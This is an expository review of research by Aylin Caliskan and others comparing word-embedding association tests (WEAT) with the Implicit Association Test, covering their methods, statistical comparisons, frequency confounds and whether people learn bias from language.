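# Aylin Caliskan on language statistics and implicit human bias

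## The claim and the two tests behind it

Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argues that the statistics of everyday language contain the same biases that people show on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The IAT is a timed sorting task from which psychologists infer how strongly a person links two pairs of categories. In ordinary text, names of flowers tend to appear in the same contexts as pleasant words, and names of insects in the same contexts as unpleasant ones. Women's names are more closely associated with words about family, and men's names with words about careers. Caliskan argues that the resemblance between these patterns and people's own associations is systematic.

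Caliskan came to the subject from computer security. Several of her early papers, which the University of Washington Information School lists with her biography, are about identifying anonymous writers and programmers from their style. She turned to bias as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, and in 2017 she and two other computer scientists, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* in *Science*. She later worked with psychologists. She co-wrote a 2021 handbook chapter with Molly Lewis of Carnegie Mellon University and then, according to her university page, *Aylin Caliskan*, worked with Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji to trace how social groups were represented in 200 years of books.

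This work makes three claims. The first is that a measurement on a corpus (a large body of text) comes out the same way as a measurement on people. The second is that people may learn their biases from language. In the abstract of their preprint, first posted in 2016, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan raised the possibility that "mere exposure to everyday language can account for the biases". Caliskan and Lewis call this proposal the causal embedding hypothesis in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*. The third claim is that researchers can use text, and machines that learn from text, to study people. Caliskan and colleagues suggested that psychologists could check a suspected association on a corpus before recruiting participants, and that old texts might reveal the associations of people who died long ago.

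The match could hold without the other two. If prejudiced people write prejudiced sentences, the biases in text will match those in people's minds even if nobody has picked up a prejudice by reading. Researchers can use text as a tool whichever way the influence runs, as long as the match is close enough for their question.

Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" broadly, in the machine learning sense of any prior information that a system brings to a decision, so a preference for flowers over insects counts. They reserve "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of culture known to lead to harm.

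### The Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the IAT in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, and they began with flowers and insects because nearly everybody feels the same way about them. Thirty-two psychology students sat at a keyboard with one forefinger on a left-hand key and the other on a right-hand key. Words appeared on the screen one at a time, and the students sorted them as fast as they could, in five steps:

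1. Flower names (rose, tulip) go to one key and insect names (bee, wasp) to the other.
2. Pleasant words (happy, peace) go to one key and unpleasant words (rotten, ugly) to the other.
3. The two tasks alternate. Flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other.
4. Flowers and insects swap keys, and the students practise the new arrangement.
5. The two tasks alternate again, but now insects share a key with pleasant words.

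Half of the students did the two combined blocks in the opposite order. Only those blocks, steps 3 and 5, count towards the score. When flowers shared a key with pleasant words, the students sorted about as fast as they did in the simple tasks. They slowed down by about 167 milliseconds per word on average when insects shared that key instead.

To express the slowdown as an effect size, Greenwald and colleagues took logarithms of the response times, which reduces the influence of the slowest responses. For each student they subtracted the average in the easy block from the average in the hard one. They then divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation, which gave d = 0.234 / 0.173 = 1.35. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. The score reflects the order of the blocks as well as association. Across this contrast and a similar one between musical instruments and weapons,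 the slowdown was 223 milliseconds for students who did the easy block first and 129 for those who did it second.

The IAT treats response speed as a measure of association. Kurdi and Banaji (2022), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, trace this reasoning to memory experiments of the 1970s, in which people responded faster to "nurse" after seeing "doctor" than after seeing "bread". Psychologists concluded that the mind stores related concepts close together, so that one makes the other easier to process. The IAT applies the same logic to flowers and pleasantness, or to racial groups and pleasantness.

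An explicit attitude is what people report when asked. An implicit attitude, as Greenwald and colleagues defined it, is an evaluation that comes to mind automatically and affects a person's actions or judgments without the person being aware of that effect. Their students also rated flowers and insects on paper, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the IAT scores, averaging 0.19 over the two contrasts. The researchers took this as a sign that the two methods measure different things, but they also noted that the correlation may have been low because almost everyone likes flowers, which left little variation to correlate.

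Later data suggest that people's quick associations match their stated views well on some subjects and poorly on others. In *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) analysed thousands of tests that visitors had taken on a website. The correlation between IAT and self-report was 0.11 for attitudes to age, 0.29 for race and 0.69 for the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. An implicit attitude therefore need not be secret, though the agreement was weakest on some of the subjects that matter most for prejudice.

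Psychologists also dispute whose associations the IAT measures. Karpinski and Hilton argued from three studies that IAT scores reflect the associations a person has met in the environment, which the person may or may not endorse. If they are right, the match Caliskan reports between the IAT and text is much less surprising, since text is part of that environment, and is weaker evidence of what individuals believe.

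### From word contexts to vectors

The text-based counterpart rests on an old idea in linguistics, that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Caliskan and Lewis give the example of "plate" and "bowl". A program could work out from text alone that the two are alike, because many of the same words surround them. An algorithm can use the contexts in which a word appears to compute a word embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the word.

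Caliskan and colleagues used a ready-made set of word vectors from the developers of GloVe, a widely used embedding method, partly so that nobody could suspect them of tuning the vectors to produce the result. The corpus was a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), with 2.2 million distinct forms, counting capitalised and lower-case spellings separately. GloVe starts by counting how often each word occurs within a ten-word window of each other word. A full table of these counts would have nearly five trillion cells. The algorithm compresses it into a vector of 300 numbers per word, chosen to reproduce the pattern of the counts as closely as possible.

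The compression also lets a model link words that never occur together. Bhatia (2017), in *The semantic representation of prejudice and stereotypes*, explains this with car parts. Suppose that "car" often occurs with "gear" and with "brake", but "gear" and "brake" never occur together. Raw counts show no link between them. A model that has to represent every word with a limited set of numbers will give the two similar numbers, because both occur with "car". Caliskan and colleagues report that earlier pilot work with raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results than embeddings do.

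Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is the usual measure of how alike they are. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds the results and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

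Caliskan and colleagues modeled the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the IAT, with cosine similarity in place of response speed. They assumed that people would find it easy to sort words with the same key if those words lie close together in the embedding. They took their word lists from published IATs. Each test uses two sets of target words, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words).

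The basic unit is a score for a single word w:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

A positive score means that w is closer to the words in A, and a negative score means that it is closer to the words in B. Caliskan and Lewis calculate the score for the word "home", with three male words (he, him, man) as A and three female words (she, her, woman) as B. Its similarities to the male words are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25, which average 0.21. Its similarities to the female words are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.80, which average 0.76. The score is therefore about −0.55, which means that "home" is much closer to the female words.

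One word proves little, so the test statistic adds up the scores over whole sets:

s(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y)

This number is positive if flower words are more closely associated with pleasant words than insect words are. Caliskan and colleagues use a permutation test to judge whether the result could come from a chance division of the words. They pool the target words, consider the ways of splitting the pool into equal halves, and compute the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger number than the real division into flowers and insects. There are 12,870 such splits for two sets of eight words and more than a hundred trillion for two sets of 25.

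Finally, there is an effect size, which has the look of the IAT's d:

effect size = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y together)

With this apparatus the 2017 team got a result in the human direction for every IAT that it tried.

The two effect sizes look alike but describe different things, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. A large d on the IAT means the slowdown is large compared with how much people differ from one another, while a large WEAT effect means the flower words separate cleanly from the insect words. The single embedding pools everyone whose writing went into the corpus, so the WEAT can't show how much individuals differ or how many of them hold the bias. Likewise, a tiny p-value indicates that the division between the two word lists isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show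 that another sample of writers would yield the same result.

The scales differ as well. When X and Y contain equally many words, the WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2. If the two set averages differ by D, the average over all the words lies halfway between them, at a distance of D/2 from each. The variance over all the words equals the average variance inside the two sets plus (D/2)². So the standard deviation in the denominator is at least D/2, and D divided by it is at most 2. The effect size reaches 2 when every flower has one score and every insect has another, whether the gap between those scores is 0.002 or 0.2.

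The IAT's d has no such ceiling. Its denominator is the spread of people's slowdowns around their own mean, so d could be arbitrarily large if everybody slowed down by nearly the same amount. In the 1998 experiment, Greenwald and colleagues reported a d of 2.30 for the students who did the easy blocks first, using a slightly different denominator that also puts no ceiling on d. If the WEAT's denominator counted only the spread within the word sets, an effect of 1.5 would become about 2.3. Caliskan and colleagues warn that their numbers are not directly comparable with the human ones. The two can safely be compared by direction, and perhaps by rank order.

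Both tests are also relative. Each compares two categories on a scale with two ends, so neither can distinguish a liking for flowers from a dislike of insects. Caliskan said in AIhub's *Interview with Aylin Caliskan* (2023) that the WEAT detects and quantifies implicit associations. The word "implicit" reflects the test's relation to the IAT, but it means less for an embedding than for a person, because a table of word vectors has no stated opinions for its associations to differ from.

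### Forerunners

Others had compared the IAT with text before 2017. Lynott, Kansal and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling the IAT*, used word counts instead of an embedding. They counted how often a category word such as "flower" occurred near each attribute word, with at most three other words between the two, in word sequences from more than a trillion words of web text. For each of 16 IATs, 15 of them from published articles, with 1,825 participants in all, they divided the count for the stereotypical pairings by the count for the reversed ones. These ratios accounted for about 60% of the variance in the human effect sizes, which ran as high as 3.65. This figure is rough, because there were only 16 data points and several came from the same studies of obesity or gender. Lynott and colleagues concluded that the IAT may reflect shallow links between words that people have often met together,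 rather than deep personal attitudes.

Bhatia's study is closer to Caliskan's in method. It used latent semantic analysis, an older technique for compressing word counts into vectors, on two collections of newspaper articles, one of about 52 million words from the *Los Angeles Times* and *Washington Post* and one of about 173 million from the *New York Times*. With name lists from the original race IAT, African American names were closer to negative words and White names closer to positive ones in both collections. A comparison of Latino and White surnames gave no consistent result. The bias against African American names was strongest in models with 150 to 250 dimensions and tended to be weaker in models with far fewer or far more. Models that grouped the names well by race also tended to be more biased. This fits the gears and brakes example, since the compression that lets a model generalise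 also spreads an association from a few names to the whole group.

Bhatia submitted the article in March 2016, five months before Caliskan and colleagues posted their preprint, so the two projects overlapped. In the preprint, Caliskan and colleagues claimed to show "for the first time" that standard machine learning on ordinary language produces human-like biases. That claim is somewhat too strong. Bhatia notes that Lenton, Sedikides and Bruder had already found gender stereotypes with latent semantic analysis in 2009. The 2017 paper was new in the range of biases it covered with a single test modelled on the IAT, and in its use of off-the-shelf vectors that engineers were already building into products.

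## How closely word associations match human bias

Caliskan and colleagues compared the WEAT with eight published IATs. They chose IATs about attitudes common in society at large and left out those about particular subgroups. The tests also had to use lists of words, because a word embedding has no vectors for photographs. In each row of the table, people linked the first category with the first attribute and the second category with the second attribute, and the same associations appeared in the text.

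| Categories | Attributes | People tested | IAT effect (d) | WEAT effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
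| Science, arts | Male, female | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The WEAT results match the direction of the human bias in all eight IATs. If each direction were random, this would happen only once in 256 tries, but these IATs were not a random sample. Each had already produced a sizeable effect in people, with words that psychologists had picked to represent the categories clearly. None of them used a pair on which people are neutral, so the results can't show whether the WEAT would score near zero when people have no bias.

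Across the eight pairs, larger effects in people do not correspond to larger effects in text. The gender and career test gives the largest effect in text but the smallest in people. The correlation between the two sets of effect sizes works out at about −0.14, a figure Caliskan and colleagues did not report. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and leaving out gender and career raises the correlation to about 0.53. The human figures also combine laboratory studies of a few dozen people with website data from tens of thousands, and WEAT effect sizes cannot exceed 2, which compresses the larger values. Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing the numbers directly and claimed only that the effects were large in both people and text.

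Properly testing whether word associations match the size of human bias requires many more IATs. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used 95, with about 200,000 complete responses from Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take an IAT. The topics ranged from dogs and cats to Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. WEAT scores accounted for 13% of the variance in the average human scores, a correlation of about 0.36. To get even this result, Bhatia and Walasek left out the WEAT's final division by the standard deviation, because it rescales each test by its own spread and so hides how much topics differ. Lynott and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, 60%, for 16 IATs using simple word counts.

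Bhatia and Walasek doubled the figure to 26% with another method. They took 13,915 words that people had rated for pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 9, and fitted a regression that predicts a word's rating from its vector. They used the regression to estimate the pleasantness of each topic in an IAT, then subtracted one estimate from the other. Part of the improvement comes from the human ratings, since the method no longer relies on text alone.

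The model favoured Pepsi over Coke, the reverse of the human result. Bhatia and Walasek suspect that the other meanings of "coke", a drug and a fuel, lowered its estimate for the brand. The model accounted for 55% of the variance in IATs that used words but only 12% in IATs that used pictures. A poor match may therefore be due as much to the choice of words as to a difference between the associations in text and those in people's minds.

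### Facts about the world

Text could match people's associations because both reflect the same facts. To test how well embeddings capture such facts, Caliskan and colleagues used the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), a variant of the WEAT that scores one word at a time. For an occupation such as "nurse", they took its average similarity to female words, subtracted its average similarity to male words, and divided by the standard deviation of all those similarities. Across 50 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job, according to 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

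Caliskan and colleagues repeated the exercise with first names that both men and women have. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 US census. They suggested that the age of the census data might explain the slightly weaker result.

The embedding's associations between gender and work track the labour market very closely. People who are quick to pair women with nursing may simply have noticed that most nurses are women, and so may writers who call nurses "she". Agreement between text and the IAT on such subjects is therefore weak evidence that either writers or test-takers are prejudiced. This explanation works less well for the tests of pleasantness, because there are no comparable statistics showing that insects are unpleasant or that African American names belong with unpleasant words. However, newspapers' choice of which events to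 cover could produce the association with African American names without any dislike on the part of individual writers.

There is also evidence that text reflects beliefs about jobs as well as facts about them. In a study that Caliskan and Lewis review, Garg and colleagues (2018) compared an embedding's gender scores for various occupations with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female those occupations are. The ratings, which other researchers supplied, accounted for 66% of the variance in the scores, while the actual shares of women and men in the jobs accounted for 45%.

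Caliskan and colleagues compared word associations with behaviour only once, using a résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. When Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on the names from that experiment, the European American ones were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Both results favour European American names, but the comparison does not include any measure of what the employers themselves associated with the names.

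### Comparing languages

If word associations in text systematically match people's implicit biases, speakers of languages whose text contains stronger stereotypes should show stronger stereotypes themselves. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested this for the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family. They used IAT scores from more than 650,000 people in 39 countries who took the test on Project Implicit between 2005 and 2016. They adjusted the scores for age, gender and block order, averaged them by country, and matched each country with its most widely spoken language.

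For the text data, Lewis and Lupyan used embeddings of Wikipedia in 25 languages and of film and television subtitles in 20. Native speakers translated the test words, except for Filipino, for which the researchers used dictionaries. Names such as "John" and "Amy" have no real translations, so they replaced them with words such as "man" and "woman". When a word had male and female forms, such as "niños" and "niñas" (children) in Spanish, they compared the male form only with male words and the female form only with female words.

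In 22 of the 25 languages, text linked men with careers and women with family. The strength of this link correlated with speakers' average IAT scores at 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles. With so few languages, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the Wikipedia correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.74.

The national differences behind these correlations are also very small. Individuals' IAT scores averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.36, while the adjusted country averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The variance between countries is therefore less than 1% of the variance between individuals. Word associations can correlate moderately with average IAT scores across languages and still explain almost nothing about why one person scores higher than another.

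Two features of the data complicate the comparison. Everyone took the IAT in English, and Lewis and Lupyan had to assume that most people were native speakers of their country's main language. They argue that this makes their test conservative, since taking the IAT in English should weaken any effect of participants' native languages. Population age is the more serious complication. Countries with older populations had higher IAT scores, even after the adjustment for each participant's age. Across the 25 languages, this correlation was 0.61, stronger than the correlation between IAT scores and word associations in text.

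Lewis and Lupyan then ran a preregistered test on 31 other IATs and about 27,000 British and American participants. Associations that were stronger in American than in British text tended to be stronger in American participants too, with a correlation of about 0.3. Both groups took the IATs in the same language, and the tests covered much more than gender.

They also found that the share of a language's job titles with separate male and female forms, like "waiter" and "waitress", correlated with its speakers' IAT scores at 0.57. Speakers of languages with grammatical gender, however, did not differ reliably from other speakers. Together, the share of gendered titles and the career stereotype in text accounted for 41% to 45% of the variance between languages.

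Grammatical gender can also make the measure fail. Caliskan and Lewis describe a Polish example from a different WEAT, which pairs gender with science. The Polish result went against the stereotype, although Polish participants' IAT scores went with it. Most of the science words in the Polish IAT were grammatically feminine, which pulled them towards words for women. When researchers removed the direction in the vector space that corresponds to grammatical gender, the Polish result agreed with the IAT.

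The result for Turkish also went against the stereotype, and grammatical gender can't explain it because Turkish has none. Caliskan and Lewis suggest that the Turkish embeddings may be poor, since the usual ways of preparing training text may not suit the language. They also point out that Turkish uses the same pronouns for men and women, so writers mention gender mainly when they want to stress it. A Turkish writer might specify "kadın doktor" (woman doctor) because the reader would otherwise picture a man. A program that counts contexts would then link women with doctors more strongly than Turkish speakers do.

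Both explanations are plausible, but researchers looked for them because the text didn't match the IAT. If they treat every match as confirmation and every mismatch as a fault in the embedding, the comparison no longer tests whether the two agree. The Polish correction would be more convincing if researchers chose it beforehand and applied it to all gendered languages, including those where the results were already as expected.

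### Implicit or explicit attitudes

Text appears to match people's quick associations better than their stated opinions. In *Echoes of Culture*, Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024) compared embeddings with the attitudes of about 100,000 English-speaking participants in the United States towards 55 topics, such as rich and poor, dogs and cats, or love and money. Associations in contemporary English text correlated strongly with implicit attitudes but not with explicit ones. The correlation with implicit attitudes was also strong for English books from the past 200 years and for most of the 53 other languages tested.

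This persistence shows how widely people share many of the associations, but it also makes the match less specific. If old books and foreign text also predict how Americans respond today, much of the agreement must come from preferences that many cultures share. Lewis and Lupyan looked more narrowly at the part of an association that differs between languages and found moderate correlations.

Their results do not show a clear contrast between explicit and implicit attitudes. The career stereotype in subtitles had almost no correlation with the attitudes people reported (−0.08). In Wikipedia the correlation was 0.34, which was not statistically significant, but with only 25 languages it is also not clearly different from the 0.48 for implicit attitudes.

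Bhatia and Walasek studied more topics and found a sharper difference between IAT scores and self-reports. Their improved model accounted for 26% of the variance in IAT scores but had a statistically reliable relationship with only three of 11 self-report measures. Of those measures, it best predicted how participants thought their culture regarded the topics, accounting for 13% of the variance. The model also added information that self-reports lacked. People's stated preferences alone accounted for 24% of the variance in IAT scores, and adding the model's estimates raised the figure to 41%.

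Text does match the results of other surveys. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) found that biases in embeddings on average closely mirror survey data on beliefs about kinds of people. Lewis and Lupyan found correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 between embeddings and explicit ratings of how masculine or feminine 4,671 English words are. These surveys asked what people believe about others or what a word suggests to them, whereas many of the measures that text fails to predict ask what people personally like. The more important divide may therefore be between shared associations and personal preferences. This would fit Karpinski and Hilton's view that the IAT reflects a person's environment.

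Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) argue in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* that the WEAT mixes explicit and implicit attitudes, because a corpus contains both deliberate opinions and unintended patterns, and an embedding combines them. They counted a sentence as explicit if it paired the name of a category with an evaluative word, as in "Flower is not beautiful", and as implicit if it used an example of the category instead, as in "Rose is beautiful".

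Wang and colleagues removed the explicit sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia and social media corpora and ran the WEAT again. Most scores changed significantly. The changes were larger for race and for a comparison of China with America than for flowers and weapons, and larger in Wikipedia than on social media. This is what one would expect if people are careful about what they say in public on sensitive subjects.

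Their dividing line is open to doubt, though. A person who writes that roses are beautiful is stating an opinion as deliberately as one who writes that flowers are. The implicit scores from the reduced corpora also did not always agree with those that Wang and colleagues got by classifying the sentiment of individual sentences, which suggests that at least one of the two methods does not measure what it is meant to. The objection also does not contradict Charlesworth and Cunningham, because explicit statements could shift the WEAT score for a single topic while the scores still put many topics in roughly the right order.

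### The problem of rare names

The most damaging evidence against the WEAT concerns race. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether American metropolitan areas with more biased language also have more biased people. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 areas. Many areas had too few tweets to train an embedding from scratch, so they first trained a common one on a sample from all areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the race WEAT on each resulting embedding, using the same names and pleasant and unpleasant words as Caliskan and colleagues, and averaged five repetitions.

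Van Loon and colleagues found that areas with a higher WEAT score for anti-Black bias also had higher average IAT scores, but that this correlation mostly disappeared when they controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets relative to White names. It fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Controlling instead for poverty, education, population, density, rural households and region lowered it only to 0.22. With the name-frequency control, the WEAT's relationships with self-reported bias, racial resentment, opposition to affirmative action and residential segregation also lost significance. Before that control, three of those four had run opposite to the expected direction. For instance, areas with more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores.

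Van Loon and colleagues attribute the result to how embeddings treat rare words. Negative words are on average rarer than positive ones, and embedding algorithms tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words even if nobody has written anything negative about the people who have it. In areas with few Black residents, Black names are rare on Twitter, and WEAT scores indicate anti-Black bias.

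The IAT averages may also depend on an area's racial make-up, because they cover all respondents there. Black Americans as a group show no preference for White people on the IAT, or even a preference for Black people. An area with more Black residents would therefore tend to have both lower IAT scores and more frequent Black names, whatever its residents write.

Other researchers have confirmed that frequency alone can produce a score. Van Loon and colleagues note that *Wolfe and Caliskan* (2021) found WEAT bias against names typical of ethnic minorities to be highly correlated with the names' frequency. The problem therefore also appears in Caliskan's own later work. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) describes a more direct test for gender, in which researchers shuffled the words of a corpus, destroying their meaningful contexts but keeping their frequencies.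 Bias scores should then have been unrelated to frequency, but a relationship remained. With GloVe, the method behind the 2017 results, frequent words tended to come out as male and rare words as female.

It is unclear how much this undermines the 2017 table. Caliskan and colleagues had already dropped some African American names because they were too rare in the web crawl, and had removed an equal number of European American names at random to keep the lists balanced. This removed the rarest names but did not make the remaining ones equally common, so the test of race and pleasantness is more exposed to frequency effects than a test whose word lists have similar frequencies. Frequency is a bigger problem for the study by van Loon and colleagues than for a single WEAT, because name frequency varied from area to area along with the attitudes they wanted to predict. Lynott and colleagues had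 found a match with the IAT using word counts without embeddings, so the geometry of embeddings can't explain all of the agreement between text and people.

Van Loon and colleagues recommend that researchers control for the frequency of the words they test, or use embeddings designed to ignore it. The researchers who shuffled the corpus prefer a score based on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than would be expected from their separate frequencies. This score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male associations. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Associations measured, stereotypes conveyed* that nobody has yet properly established that embedding scores capture the stereotypes a text conveys to readers. They propose testing this with survey experiments on human readers.

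## Whether people learn their biases from language

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used the match they found in 2017 to propose a new null hypothesis for the origins of prejudice, meaning the explanation that researchers should assume until evidence rules it out. They argued that someone who treats one group worse than another may simply be reproducing patterns absorbed along with the language. Under their proposal, anyone who wants to blame deliberate hostility or an institution must first show that this unthinking absorption isn't enough to explain the behavior.

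This is an unusual null hypothesis. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, and a good enough trial can reject it. The 2017 null hypothesis is that a particular cause is at work. It is very hard to reject because almost everyone grows up surrounded by language, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. The match between biases in text and in people is a good reason to investigate the idea, but it does little to justify putting the burden of proof on everyone else.

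Bryson was more cautious in a footnote to a blog post about the paper, explaining that the team had shown that children could learn prejudice from the way people use words, but not that they do. Bryson added that this possibility makes it more likely that they do.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

A child who hears that men make better scientists than women may come to believe it. Caliskan and Lewis's causal embedding hypothesis proposes that a child might also acquire this stereotype without ever hearing it stated, by repeatedly hearing "scientist" in the same contexts as "he" and "man".

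They compare their approach to ideal observer analysis, a method from psychology for working out how well a learner with unlimited memory and attention could do with the available information. A word embedding gives a similar estimate of what someone could in principle learn from a body of text. The hypothesis is that people use this information, but it doesn't specify how. It could therefore be true even if the brain works nothing like GloVe, but evidence that people fail to pick up associations plainly present in what they hear and read would refute it.

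The same match could arise in other ways. People's biases could shape what they write, which Caliskan and Lewis consider almost certainly true. Language could still shape biases too, since the next generation could learn from the text that biased people produce. Or something else in society could shape both language and biases, as the make-up of the workforce may do for gender and jobs. Anthony Greenwald, the IAT's lead developer, found this kind of common cause more plausible than the idea that implicit biases shape language.

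The hypothesis doesn't easily explain why groups that share a language can differ in their biases. As Bryson recounts, the original IAT study also tested Korean Americans and Japanese Americans, and each group found it easier to pair its own names with pleasant words. Both groups live among English speakers, so the statistics of English as a whole can't explain their opposite preferences. Bryson attributes these preferences to people finding their own group and familiar things pleasant.

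Caliskan and Lewis suggest an explanation for a similar case, the difference between Black and White Americans' scores on the race IAT. The two groups live in partly separate communities and so may hear and read different language. This is plausible, but it could reconcile the hypothesis with almost any result unless somebody records what each group hears and reads.

### Which changes first

Greenwald proposed distinguishing between the explanations by measuring an association in texts and in IAT scores over the same series of years to see which changed first. If the texts changed first, that would favour the view that language shapes minds, while an earlier change in IAT scores would favour the reverse. If both changed together, a common cause would be the more natural explanation.

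The test would be less decisive than it looks, because a common cause can affect text before it affects people's associations. Newspapers write about a new law within days, while readers may take months to get used to it. Text would then change first even if reading had not changed anyone's associations.

Caliskan and Lewis reported that no study had yet followed the two together over time. Extensive IAT data now exists. Charlesworth and Banaji's *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* used more than 7.1 million tests that Americans took between 2007 and 2020. Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, and changed little for age, disability and body weight. But a long, smooth decline does little to answer Greenwald's question, because any two things that decline together will appear related. A sudden change of direction is more useful because researchers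 can date it.

In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) found that bias among 2.5 million new American respondents increased from 2021 to 2024 on all seven topics they studied. The increases were largest for sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone, at 6% to 13% on the implicit measures. Implicit attitudes also changed direction earlier than explicit ones. Text from the same years could show whether word associations changed direction even earlier.

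Charlesworth and colleagues also used a method that would suit such a study, the Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. They applied it to attitudes and Google searches about "sexual grooming", the subject of a moral panic directed at gay and transgender people, with lags of one to six months in both directions. This was not Greenwald's test, because searches show what people look up rather than which words occur together, but researchers could run the same analysis on monthly word associations.

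If adults mainly carried associations absorbed over a lifetime of language, average biases should shift slowly, as younger people replace older ones. Yet earlier data from the project show change within generations, most strongly among the young. Recent experience must therefore have a considerable influence, whether or not it comes through language. This is compatible with Charlesworth and Cunningham's finding that 200 years of books correlate with present-day implicit attitudes, because that correlation depends on how topics compare with one another. Their order can stay much the same while the average on one topic falls by more than half.

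### What children can learn, and what they hear

Infants can learn from statistics in speech. Caliskan and Lewis cite an experiment by Saffran and colleagues (1996), in which eight-month-olds found the boundaries between words in a continuous stream of speech by tracking which sounds occurred together. In the phrase "pretty baby", for example, the two syllables of "baby" occur together far more reliably than "ty" and "ba". Other experiments suggest that infants also track regularities in what they see and in how people behave.

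Learning a stereotype would take much more than this. The infants had to notice which sounds followed which, while the indirect links in an embedding may join words from sentences that a child hears months apart. The infant experiments show that people start out with a general ability to learn patterns from speech, but not whether that ability extends to such distant links.

Stereotypes appear early and strengthen with age. When researchers ask children to draw a scientist, about 60% of kindergartners draw a man, and by high school about 80% do. Few children know any scientists personally, so most must learn this stereotype elsewhere, but they could learn it from pictures and television as well as from words.

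If children learn gender stereotypes from language statistics, the stereotypes must be present in the language they encounter. Molly Lewis and colleagues trained embeddings on popular contemporary books for children up to age five and tested the embeddings with the WEAT. The books associated men with careers and maths, and women with family, language and art. These biases were stronger than in a comparable amount of adult fiction.

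Charlesworth and colleagues examined more than 65 million words from a wider range of material, including speech to and by children, older children's books, and films and television programmes for children. Gender bias was consistent across these sources, with a pooled estimate of 0.57. Words for women and girls were closer to words such as "shy" and "gentle", and words for men and boys to words such as "tough" and "direct". Unlike Lewis and colleagues, they found about as much bias in language for children as in language for adults.

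Both findings may be right, because they concern different material. Authors of picture books freely choose their invented characters' roles, and the books may exaggerate stereotypes in a way that parents' everyday conversation does not. The disagreement matters for how much weight to give books, but the causal hypothesis requires only that children's language be biased, not that it be more biased than adults'. Both studies found that bias, but neither measured the associations of the children who had heard or read the material.

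### Newspaper readers

In *Are You What You Read?*, Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019) measured people's associations alongside their reading. They compared readers of two British newspapers, the *Daily Mail*, which generally opposes immigration, and the *Guardian*, which generally supports it. They used Google to count how often words for immigrants appeared in the same documents as positive and negative words on each newspaper's website. They then used these counts to build an immigration IAT whose words had more negative associations in the *Mail* than in the *Guardian*.

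A screening questionnaire hid the purpose of the study by asking about commuting and web browsers as well as newspapers. After exclusions, 160 people remained, 76 who preferred the *Mail* and 84 who preferred the *Guardian*. *Mail* readers had an average IAT score of 0.91 and *Guardian* readers 0.79, where higher scores mean more negative associations with immigrants. The difference was in the predicted direction (d = 0.31), but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Among people who read their paper at least once a week, the difference was larger and statistically significant (d = 0.43, p = 0.013).

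Lynott and colleagues had registered the overall comparison in advance, and had also predicted that the effect might be larger among people who relied more exclusively on one newspaper. This makes the result for regular readers more credible than an unplanned finding, but the evidence is still weak. They calculated that a study would need at least 352 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size.

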